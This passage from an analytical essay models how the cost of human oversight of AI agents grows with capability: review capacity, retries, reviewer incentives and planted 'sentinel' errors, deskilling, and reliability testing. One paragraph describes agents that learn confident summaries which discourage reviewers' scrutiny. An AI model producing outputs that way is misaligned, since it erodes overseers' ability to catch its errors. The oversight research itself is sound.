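| 200 | 50% | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| 400 | 25% | 90.5 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 12.5% | 181.0 | 162.9 |

When output doubles from 100 to 200, escapes rise sixfold, an apparent elasticity of 2.6. The elasticity falls to 1.4 between 200 and 400, and to 1.2 between 400 and 800. A team that extrapolated from its first few months over capacity would greatly overestimate how fast escapes would grow later.

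Escapes grow linearly with the number of changes both below and above review capacity, but five times faster above it. Below capacity, each extra change adds 0.045 escapes on average, because someone reads it and misses a fifth of the problems. Above capacity, each extra change adds 0.226, because the reviewers have no time left to read it. The number of escapes doesn't jump at capacity, and far above capacity it grows almost in proportion to output.

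These figures are counts of risky changes, not monetary costs. The cost of reading everything still grows only in proportion to volume, and the capacity limit doesn't change that.

The cost can grow superlinearly only if one of the other terms changes as agents improve. Gholinejad assumes that more capable agents attempt more ambitious changes, which rely on more project knowledge. But the affected share rises more slowly as n grows, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Raising n from 5 to 10 increases the share from 23 to 40 per cent, and raising n to 20 increases it to 64 per cent.

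A fall in d would do more damage. The model keeps d fixed, although Gholinejad recognises that an agent's work may become too deep for its reviewers to judge. If a reviewer caught only 40 per cent of affected changes instead of 80, it would take about three independent readings to catch nearly as many as before. If that happened while capability doubled, the review time per change would have an elasticity of about 1.6. This estimate is optimistic, because reviewers who lack the same knowledge will tend to miss the same problems, so a third reading may add very little. The paper has no data on how d changes with capability, so this remains only a possibility.

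The probability s that knowledge is out of date could also rise, because agents that change a system faster may make its documentation go stale faster. Gholinejad counts governance as keeping up only if s does not rise with output. If s rose from 5 to 20 per cent as output rose from 100 to 400 changes, about 215 affected changes would escape each week, compared with 72 if s stayed at 5 per cent.

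Five per cent may already be too low a value for s. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public GitHub repositories and found that about 49 per cent contained a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named locations in the repository, 9.5 to 22 per cent of those locations could not be found, depending on how the references are interpreted. This is only a rough guide to s, because a broken reference isn't necessarily a harmful instruction.

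Lowering s would reduce risk without more reading. At 400 changes a week, lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent would cut escapes from 72 to about 16. The work needed to do this would count as record-keeping, which is part of governance but separate from human review. The amount of work would depend on how much project knowledge there is and how often it changes. A firm that compared only review hours with output would miss both the record-keeping and the drop in escapes.

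### Paying to review failed attempts

Failed attempts by agents can also create work for reviewers, since someone may have to look at each failure before the agent tries again. The amount of extra work depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every further minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. The 50 per cent time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a five-hour horizon completes a five-hour task half the time, a ten-hour task a quarter of the time and a 40-hour task once in 256 attempts.

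In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard survival model that lets the hazard change over time. It gives the probability of success as

P = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

where t is the length of the task, T is the time horizon and κ is a shape parameter. A κ of 1 brings back the constant hazard. If κ is below 1, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. Ord puts κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Hamilton's estimates for leading models ran from 0.6 to 0.9, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

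The 80 per cent horizon also counts against a constant hazard, which would make it about three times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was four to six times shorter. With a κ of 0.7, it would be about five times shorter.

Suppose a firm has its agent retry a task until it succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance P, the agent needs 1/P attempts on average. A reviewer on $150 an hour checks every attempt and always recognises a failure. Each review takes 20 per cent of the time a person would need to do the task, so it costs $30 for each hour of task length. These are illustrative values, and they give the following review costs for each successful result:

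| Shape of the curve | 8-hour task, 5-hour horizon | 40-hour task, 5-hour horizon | 40-hour task, 20-hour horizon | 80-hour task, 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (constant hazard) | $728 | $307,200 | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| κ = 0.7 | $629 | $23,427 | $3,700 | $7,400 |
| κ = 0.6 | $602 | $13,410 | $3,431 | $6,863 |

With κ at 0.7 and a five-hour horizon, the review cost rises from $629 for an eight-hour task to $23,427 for a 40-hour one. A task five times as long costs 37 times as much to review, an elasticity of about 2.2. Each review costs five times as much, and the rest of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which rises from 2.6 to 19.5.

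But these two cases differ only because the firm has given the same agent a task far beyond its ability. If the agent's horizon doubles from 20 to 40 hours and the task doubles from 40 to 80, the agent still needs 3.1 attempts on average, so the cost only doubles, from $3,700 to $7,400. The elasticity is 1 for every value of κ, because the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. The choice between survival curves therefore doesn't affect this result, although it changes the cost of the 40-hour task at a five-hour horizon more than twentyfold.

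If the firm keeps assigning 40-hour tasks while its agents improve, the cost falls from $23,427 with a five-hour horizon to about $7,500 with a ten-hour horizon, $3,700 with a 20-hour horizon and $2,400 with a 40-hour horizon.

The review cost grows faster than capability only if task length does too. If the horizon doubles from 20 to 40 hours but the firm triples the length of its tasks from 40 to 120 hours, the review cost rises from $3,700 to about $16,100, an elasticity of 2.1 with respect to the horizon.

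A firm has good reason not to give an agent tasks much longer than its horizon. A person on $150 an hour would do the 40-hour task for $6,000, about a quarter of the $23,427 it costs to review a five-hour agent's attempts at it. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, reviewing its work would cost more than doing the task by hand once the task was more than about 3.3 times as long as the horizon. If the agent takes 80 steps per hour of task length and each step costs 22 cents, running it costs $17.60 per hour of task length, and the limit drops to about twice the horizon. Near that limit, a task that is 10 per cent longer costs about 18 per cent more to review, so the cost of review still grows faster than task length, but much less steeply than the $23,427 figure suggests.

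Retries don't raise the overhead ratio either. Each attempt costs $17.60 to run and $30 to review for every hour of task length, so the ratio of oversight cost to execution cost is 1.7 however many attempts the agent needs. The ratio changes only if prices change. If the cost of a step fell to 5 cents, the ratio would rise to 7.5. This would support the by-share version, but the rise would come from cheaper steps rather than failed attempts.

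### What the retry model assumes

The 20 per cent rule is the model's most important assumption. It makes checking an 80-hour task take twice as long as checking a 40-hour one, so the model cannot be evidence that checking time grows in proportion to task length. If checking time grew with an elasticity of 1.3, as in the earlier per-task example, doubling both the task length and the horizon would multiply total checking time by about 2.5. The calculation shows how much retries add to total checking time, but not how the time needed for a single review grows with task length.

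The argument also assumes that a person reviews every failure. If automated tests could reject all the failed attempts, the firm would pay for only one human review per success. The 40-hour task would then cost $1,200 to review, even with a five-hour horizon. Tests that caught 90 per cent of the failures would cut the review cost from $23,427 to about $3,400.

A five-hour horizon, close to that of Claude Opus 4.5, is also out of date, since Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. With that horizon, the average review cost for a 40-hour task is about $6,000, almost exactly what a person would charge to do it. The dollar figures will keep changing as horizons lengthen, and agents may have shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. The relationship between task length and horizon matters more than any one figure.

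The assumption that each attempt is independent is more doubtful. METR ran sets of repeated attempts, each with the same model on the same task. Zhao reports a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of these sets, compared with about 60 per cent if they had been independent. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than the average success rate suggests.

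How much this costs depends on when the firm gives up. An agent with a 20-hour horizon succeeds in 32 per cent of attempts at 40-hour tasks. In the most extreme case, it always succeeds at 32 per cent of these tasks and never at the others. A firm that tries each task once still pays $3,700 in review for each success, but leaves 68 per cent of its tasks undone. If it allows up to five attempts, it gets no more successes and pays about $13,700 for each. METR's data lie between this case and fully independent attempts, so a firm should be less willing to pay for repeated attempts than the retry model implies.

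Zhao also challenges the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Horizon curves compare different tasks, some of which are harder than others of the same length. If the hard ones account for most of the failures, the curve can show a declining hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Zhao proves that many fitted curves are compatible with a declining, constant or rising hazard within tasks. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data release, they suggest that the hazard doesn't decline within a task, but this result rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

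If most fatal mistakes happen early, a reviewer's quick check after the first few steps could stop many bad runs before they use much money or attention. If mistakes are just as likely later, an early check would miss many of them, and the firm would need to check throughout the run or wait until the end.

Checking along the way can save money, but only if the work divides into parts that a reviewer can judge separately. With a 40-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, reviewing an 80-hour task as a whole costs $7,400 per success. If the firm can split it into eight ten-hour tasks, review each one and repeat only those that fail, the cost drops to about $3,100. With a task like METR's debugging example, however, someone checking the last ten hours may have to understand the previous 70, and the review would then take far longer than 20 per cent of a ten-hour task.

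## The argument from rare errors

A more reliable agent is cheaper to oversee in some ways, because reviewers see fewer failed attempts and the firm has less damage to repair. But when errors are rare, reviewers have little reason to look carefully and little practice at finding mistakes, and it is harder to prove how reliable the agent is. Each of these effects could raise the cost of oversight as agents improve.

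### Paying for attention

Suppose a firm pays someone to review an agent's results, a share p of which are wrong. The firm can find out whether a final result is right, but not how hard the reviewer looked. A careful check takes $5 worth of the reviewer's time and effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. The firm pays a bonus for every correct result. Since a check raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8p, the reviewer gains from checking only if the bonus is at least $5 / (0.8p), or $6.25 / p. With a smaller bonus, the reviewer does better by approving everything and collecting the bonus for results that were already right.

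| Agent's error rate (p) | Tasks per error (1/p) | Bonus needed for each correct result | log(1/p), relative to p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $62.50 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | $625 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $6,250 | 3 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends linearly on accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment per task must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the firm wants. Paying only for a random sample of results doesn't help, because the bonus on each sampled result has to be larger. The payment is high because the firm pays for every correct result, and nearly all of them would have been correct without a check.

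Yin and colleagues also consider every other scheme that pays by accuracy alone, including non-linear bonuses and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. They conclude that the payment still grows without bound as p approaches zero, but their lower limit for these schemes is much weaker. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it is proportional to log(1/p), which triples as p falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

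The firm could avoid even this slower growth by pooling more results as errors become rarer. Suppose it pays one bonus for a batch of 1/p results, and only if all of them are correct. A reviewer who checks everything earns the bonus about 82 per cent of the time, and one who checks nothing earns it about 37 per cent. A bonus of about $11 for each result in the batch is enough to make checking worthwhile, and the firm pays about $9 a result on average, whatever p is. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, however, the batch would contain 1,000 results and the bonus would be about $11,000. Few people would check that many results with nearly a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, unless the firm paid them a large premium.

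A different model, in Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025), supports the basic incentive argument. In the model, people and AI do different tasks in investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

Whether growth proportional to 1/p counts as superlinear again depends on how capability is measured. If capability means the number of tasks an agent completes per error, it equals 1/p and the elasticity is exactly 1. If it means accuracy, the elasticity between 90 and 99.9 per cent is about 44, because accuracy rises by only 11 per cent while the payment rises a hundredfold. If it means the agent's time horizon, the survival curves in the previous section imply an elasticity of about 1 if the hazard is constant and about 0.6 if the shape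 parameter is 0.6, for tasks of a fixed length well within the horizon. These figures count every failure as an error that a reviewer would have to find.

If the firm instead lengthens its tasks as fast as the horizon grows, the error rate stays the same and the paradox does not arise. The paradox is a problem for work that agents do almost perfectly, where the firm is also most tempted to skip the check.

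According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business publication, a rational firm might respond to the paradox by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. None of these choices would appear in the firm's accounts as higher oversight costs.

### Planting errors

The firm can avoid the growing payment by rewarding reviewers only where their effort makes a difference. Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the firm puts an error into the AI's output and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer doesn't know which tasks are sentinels, so they have to check every task to earn the bonuses.

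If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is b, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort e at which

ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q(e) is the chance that effort e catches an error, c(e) is the cost of that effort, and the primes mark how fast each rises with effort. The left side is the gain from slightly more effort and the right side is its cost. The agent's error rate p does not appear in the equation, so the firm can sustain the same effort at the same cost however rarely the agent fails.

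Suppose the check costs $5, as before, and one task in 20 is a sentinel. The bonus has to be at least $125, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $125 = $5. The reviewer earns it on 4 per cent of tasks, so the firm pays an average of $5 a task. If each sentinel costs $20 to prepare, that adds $1 a task. Only 19 tasks in 20 are real, so the total cost is about $6.30 for each real task. By comparison, the linear scheme needs a bonus of $6,250 when p is 0.1 per cent.

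A bounty for catching the agent's genuine errors would also work in principle. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bounty would have to be $6,250, and the average cost to the firm would again be $5 a task. A reviewer who handled 50 tasks a day would earn one bounty every 25 working days. At an error rate of 0.001 per cent, the same reviewer would earn one about every ten years, which is too rare to keep anyone's attention, whereas sentinels allow the firm to reward reviewers often enough to keep them attentive.

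Sentinels may become more expensive to make as agents improve. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing old errors that people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but they have to resemble natural mistakes. Old errors are realistic, but a firm needs a stock of them, and a more reliable agent adds to that stock more slowly. A convincing mistake in an eight-hour software task also takes more work to construct than a wrong label on a photograph. If the reviewer misses it, the firm has to remove it before the work goes live. The theorem shows that the cost does not depend on the error rate, but each sentinel could still cost more to prepare as tasks get harder.

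Yin and colleagues tested their method on data labelling, using a political survey and a protein dataset. Combining sentinels with a better choice of which items to label cut the budget by about 80 per cent on the survey and 70 per cent on the proteins, for the same statistical precision. They assumed that reviewers respond to bonuses as the model predicts, so these results don't show how real reviewers would behave.

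A firm can also direct reviewers to the tasks where the agent is likely to fail. Suppose 0.1 per cent of all results are wrong, but 80 per cent of the errors fall in the 2 per cent of tasks that the agent marks as doubtful. The error rate among those tasks is then 4 per cent, and even under the linear scheme the bonus needed for them is about $156, or just over $3 when averaged over all tasks. The other fifth of the errors would go unchecked. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, likewise suggests automating the decisions on which an AI is confident and moving people to harder ones. This approach works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

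The assumption that firms can't observe effort is too strong for many workplaces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests recording whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. A firm with such records could pay reviewers for time spent checking rather than for accuracy. The paper warns that this recording is workplace surveillance, and that the measures may stop being informative once people know about the tracking.

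### Keeping reviewers' skill

A motivated reviewer must also be able to find the error. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The paper argues that someone who approves one routine action after another starts making quick judgements, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Over months, the same person does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.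 The agents would then seem more reliable partly because their reviewers had become worse at catching errors.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, give the loss of skill a mathematical form. Their model describes a worker who performs a task less well than the AI does when the AI is functioning. A share h of the work goes through the worker, and the AI fails with probability π, leaving the worker to do the task unaided. The worker gains skill at a rate proportional to φπh, where φ is the speed of learning, and loses it at a rate proportional to γ(1 − h), where γ is the speed of forgetting. Skill stays level when the two are equal:

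h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, π falls and the required h rises. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calls this the "reliability paradox". For software development, he sets the failure rate at 30 per cent, φ at 0.60 and γ at 0.55, and by the formula people have to work on about 75 per cent of cases to keep their skill. For radiology, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, φ at 0.40 and γ at 0.45, they have to work on about 92 per cent.

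A radiology department that followed this rule would give up nearly all the labour its AI could save. But because the cost of human work starts high and h cannot exceed 1, the cost has little room to grow. If the failure rate in the software example fell from 30 to 3 per cent, h would rise from 75 to 97 per cent. At $30 a case, the cost of human work would rise from about $2,260 to about $2,900 per 100 cases, and it could never exceed $3,000. A tenfold gain in reliability would therefore raise the cost by 29 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.11.

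The high starting level is uncertain. Bauer chose his values to fit the rough size of published findings, and did not estimate the rates of learning and forgetting directly. He also shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. If people learned half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the share for radiology would drop from 92 to 67 per cent. If they learned just as much, greater reliability wouldn't raise the share. Bauer doubts that people learn much from checking, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only about 20 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can mislead people, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking.

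In the model, skill also depends on the *share* of cases that people work on. A surgeon or a programmer more plausibly needs a certain number of hours of practice, however many cases the agents handle. If so, keeping one reviewer in practice has a roughly fixed cost, and that cost becomes a smaller share of the budget as the agents do more work.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests that much less practice than Bauer's figures imply could still help. In its simulations, people with constant access to a highly capable AI ended with a skill level of 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, they ended at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high. The simulations assume rules for how people learn and forget, so the estimated gain is only as reliable as those rules.

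The evidence that people lose skill is stronger than the evidence for any formula. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI after routinely using AI assistance. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Critics dispute that the AI caused the fall, according to Bauer, and a correction to the study has been published. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help were later worse at reading and debugging code by themselves, which is closer to what a reviewer of coding agents does. But neither study measured whether the loss grows as the AI improves, which an elasticity would require.

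The obvious remedy is regular unaided work, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends along with breaks and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. It also proposes using planted errors to find out when a reviewer needs rest or retraining. Firms may not pay for this. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave lets them lose their skill as its AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them less often. If workers can move between employers, the firm may keep them involved anyway, since people prefer jobs that build skills they can use elsewhere. In that case, part of the cost of keeping them involved is really a recruitment cost.

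### Proving that errors are rare

A firm can safely reduce its checking only if it knows that errors are rare, and it takes many trials to establish this. Suppose an agent's true error rate is ε. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − ε)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below ε, this chance has to be at most 5 per cent:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

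Showing that an agent's error rate is below a limit ε takes about 3/ε error-free trials, or about 300 for a limit of 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. If one error occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/ε. An agent's true error rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing without an error. An agent with a rate of ε/2 completes 3/ε trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of ε/10 does so 74 per cent of the time.

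Longer tasks require more work per trial. For one-hour tasks and a limit of 1 per cent, 300 trials amount to 300 task-hours, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For eight-hour tasks and a limit of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 trials amount to 24,000 task-hours. The horizon has grown eightfold and the testing 80-fold, an elasticity of 2.1. Few other calculations in favour of the hypothesis give a clearly superlinear result.

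But most of that increase comes from the stricter limit. If the firm kept the limit at 1 per cent per task, eight-hour tasks would need 2,400 task-hours of testing, an elasticity of 1. If it instead allowed the same error rate per *hour* of work, the limit for an eight-hour task would be about 8 per cent, and testing would take about 38 trials, or roughly 300 task-hours, the same as for one-hour tasks. Testing time grows faster than the horizon only if firms require a lower error rate per task for longer tasks. They might, if an error in a longer task does more harm.

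Agents are also far from meeting the 0.1 per cent limit on eight-hour tasks. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent would need a time horizon of about 5,500 hours to fail so rarely, and METR's estimates are reliable only up to 16 hours.

The previous section used illustrative prices of $17.60 to run the agent and $30 to have an expert judge the result for each hour of task length. At those prices, the 300 task-hours would cost about $14,000 and the 24,000 would cost about $1.1 million. Automatic grading would remove much of this cost, but someone would first have to write and check thousands of long tasks.

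Existing evaluations are far smaller. The January 2026 version of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human completion times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that models attempt each task about eight times, which would mean about 250 attempts at the long tasks. If an agent succeeded in all of them, and the attempts were independent, this would show an error rate below about 1.2 per cent. In the worst case, all attempts at a task would succeed or fail together, so the 250 attempts would count as no more than 31 and show only an error rate below about 9 per cent. Estimating a 50 per cent horizon takes far fewer trials than showing near-perfect reliability.

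*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models has risen three- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and do more reasoning. It is therefore getting cheaper to confirm that a new model can match last year's performance, but more expensive to test the limits of the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what their benchmarks cost to run, which would make it possible to track this part of governance cost.

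The number of trials needed doesn't depend on how much the agent is later used. If customers use the model for a million eight-hour tasks, each costing about $141 to run, a $1.1 million test adds about $1.10 per task. For a firm that runs only 1,000 such tasks on a system it has adapted to its own tools, the same test would add $1,100 per task, about eight times the cost of running it. Large developers can spread the cost over many tasks, but small deployers often can't, unless they can rely on the developer's results. The trials also have to start again with each new version of the model.

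The same arithmetic applies to audits of finished work. A firm that checks a random sample of 300 results each month and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of that month's results were wrong. The sample is a tenth of the output if the agents complete 3,000 tasks and a thousandth if they complete 300,000, so oversight by sampling gets cheaper per task as volume grows. The firm also doesn't have to pay for separate test runs. If auditors catch only 80 per cent of the errors in the results they check, the sample has to grow from 300 to 375. Audits find errors after they have happened, so they are a poor substitute for checks on irreversible actions.

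### What a check is worth when errors are rare

All three arguments assume that a firm goes on wanting as much checking, skill or proof as before. If the harm done by each error stays the same, a more reliable agent makes all of these less valuable. Suppose an error costs $1,000, and a $5 check still catches 80 per cent of errors:

| Agent's error rate | Harm a check prevents, per task | Harm remaining with a check | Harm remaining without one |
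|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| 1% | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1 |

When the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the check costs more than the expected harm it prevents. If the firm drops the check, its expected harm is $1 per task, compared with $2 for the older agent with a check. If the standard is a fixed residual risk per task, this firm no longer needs any oversight. It also no longer has to solve the contracting paradox, because it no longer wants the reviewer's attention.

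At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the check is still worth making if an error costs more than $6,250. The bonus in the linear scheme is also $6,250, because an error must cost the reviewer as much as it must cost the firm for either to gain from a check. The paradox is therefore a practical problem mainly where errors are rare and very costly. Firms that must by law keep a person in charge also face it, whether or not the check is worth its cost.

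People also have to know how reliable the agent is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done jointly with an AI. A better AI raises total output if the worker judges it accurately, because the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. But if the worker overrates the AI, effort can fall so far that a better AI lowers total output over some range.

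A firm in the same position would stop checking too soon. In the example, it should drop the $5 check once the error rate is below about 0.6 per cent, and it needs about 480 error-free results to be confident of that. It can get these results from the checks it already makes, at a cost of about $2,400. The saving lasts as long as the agent, its tasks and the harm from each error stay roughly the same.

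## The argument from higher stakes and more agents

The harm from each error may grow, because firms tend to give more capable agents wider permissions. An agent that can only read a customer's account may give a wrong answer about it. One that can also issue refunds can lose money, and one that can delete records can do irreversible damage. Better agents might therefore need more checking even as their errors become rarer. They may also work in larger groups, where one agent's mistake becomes another's input.

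### Wider permissions

Srikumar and Nguyen cite a rise in the share of tools that let agents act directly, using figures from Stein (2026). *How are AI agents used?* covers 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other software. Stein separates tools that read or analyse data from "action tools", which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

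These figures are shares of downloads, so they don't measure what agents do. A developer who installs a tool and never uses it counts as much as one whose agent calls it 10,000 times. Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers (packages of tools), and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. The protocol was new in November 2024, so the 27 per cent reflects the first tools developers published.

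The stakes may not have risen as much as the share of action tools. Stein rated the stakes using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, they usually handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

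Finance is an exception, with far more action tools than other high-stakes fields. The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as the rest. Downloads rose even faster, from about 80,000 to 14 million. Most of the growth in what agents can damage therefore seems to come from wider use, which requires more checks but doesn't make each one harder.

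The tools are also becoming more general. Those that work in open-ended settings, such as a web browser, rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. Stein argues that these are harder to govern. A firm can decide once whether to allow a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, so someone may have to look at each use. Each check therefore takes more work, regardless of how much harm an error would cause.

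### How much monitoring higher stakes justify

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how higher stakes affect spending. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in a share p of its tasks, and each error does harm L. An overseer can buy m units of monitoring per task at a price of c each. With m units, the expected harm falls from pL to pL/(1 + m), so one unit halves it and nine units cut it to a tenth. The overseer chooses m to minimise

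c·m + pL/(1 + m)

The overseer should keep buying until one more unit would prevent only c of harm, which happens when c = pL/(1 + m)². This gives

m = √(pL/c) − 1

When the stakes are large, monitoring grows roughly with their square root, so if an error does a hundred times as much harm, the overseer monitors about ten times as much.

Monitoring may also work better than this, with each unit removing the same proportion of the remaining harm. The expected harm is then pL·e^(−m), and the best amount of monitoring is m = ln(pL/c). A hundredfold rise in the stakes adds only 4.6 units to that amount, regardless of the starting level.

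A regulator might instead require the expected harm per task to stay below a fixed level R. On the first curve, this takes m = pL/R − 1 units, which is nearly proportional to the stakes when they are large. The table compares the three cases for an error rate of 1 per cent, a price of $1 a unit and a limit of $10:

| Harm from one error | Expected harm without monitoring | Cheapest overall, first curve | Cheapest overall, exponential curve | To meet the $10 limit, first curve |
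|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | $9 | $4.60 | $9 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $31 | $6.90 | $99 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $99 | $9.20 | $999 |

Whether oversight spending grows faster than capability depends on s, the elasticity of the stakes with respect to capability. On the first curve, an overseer who minimises total cost raises spending with an elasticity of about s/2, so the hypothesis holds only if the stakes more than quadruple each time capability doubles. On the exponential curve, the elasticity of spending falls as the stakes rise, and eventually drops below 1 for any fixed s. With a regulator's limit and the first curve, the elasticity of spending is about s, so the hypothesis holds if the stakes grow faster than capability. Nobody appears to have measured s. If errors also become rarer as agents improve, the hypothesis depends on how fast pL grows, rather than L alone.

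On the first curve, monitoring isn't worth buying until the expected harm exceeds the price of a unit of monitoring. Spending then grows faster, in percentage terms, than the expected harm until the harm reaches four times that price. For example, when the expected harm doubles from $2 to $4 a task, spending rises from 41 cents to $1. A firm that had only just started monitoring its agents could mistake this early growth for a lasting trend.

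Higher stakes are more likely to produce superlinear growth if each unit of monitoring also becomes more expensive, which Stein's point about browsers suggests may happen. Suppose the stakes and the price per unit of monitoring both double whenever capability doubles. Spending then doubles (an elasticity of 1) if the overseer minimises total cost on the first curve, and roughly quadruples (an elasticity of 2) under the regulator's limit.

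Whatever the shape of the curve, an overseer who minimises total cost never spends more than pL, so spending can't outgrow expected harm indefinitely.

A regulator's limit on expected harm removes that ceiling. Suppose monitoring works so poorly that halving the harm takes four times as much monitoring. Keeping the expected harm below $10 when it would otherwise be $1,000 would then cost $9,999 a task, about ten times the harm it is meant to prevent. Firms would pay this only for very valuable tasks, so the limit would in practice ban most such work.

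Negligence law works more like the cost-minimising overseer than a fixed limit. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. They describe strict liability for agents as an open legal question. Under strict liability, a firm would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. This wouldn't by itself set a limit on harm, but it would make the firm count harm to other people as its own cost, which raises the L in its calculation.

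Even square-root growth can support the by-share version of the hypothesis. If the task always costs $2 to run, the cost-minimising overseer's overhead ratio on the first curve rises from 4.5 in the first row of the table to about 50 in the last. But a firm would be unlikely to let an agent risk a $1 million error unless the task were worth more than before. If the value of the work rises with the stakes, spending on monitoring shrinks as a share of that value, so the in-total version fails.

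### Why penalties can't replace monitoring

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that deterrence depends on both the chance of catching an offender and the size of the penalty. Catching offenders is expensive and raising fines costs little, so an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell extended this theory, including to cases where offenders can't pay more than they own.

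A firm can't make this saving with its agents, because an agent has no money to lose. A regulator can fine the firm, but only up to what the firm can pay. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage in each task, and its owner has $10 million in assets. The expected harm is $10,000 a task, but the owner's expected loss is at most $100. On the table's first curve, the owner would spend $9 on monitoring instead of the $99 that would minimise the total cost to everyone. The higher the stakes, the further the oversight spending in a firm's accounts can fall below what its agents need.

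Firms can still save a lot by matching monitoring to the stakes of each task, as Srikumar and Nguyen recommend. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Suppose one task in ten has an expected harm of $1,000 and the rest 50 cents. Using the first curve and a price of $1, if the firm monitors every task equally, the lowest combined cost of monitoring and remaining harm is about $19 a task. If it spends about $31 on monitoring each risky task and nothing on the others, the average falls to about $6.70. This only works if the firm can tell in advance which tasks are risky, which is harder with general-purpose tools.

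### Pairs of agents and layers of overseers

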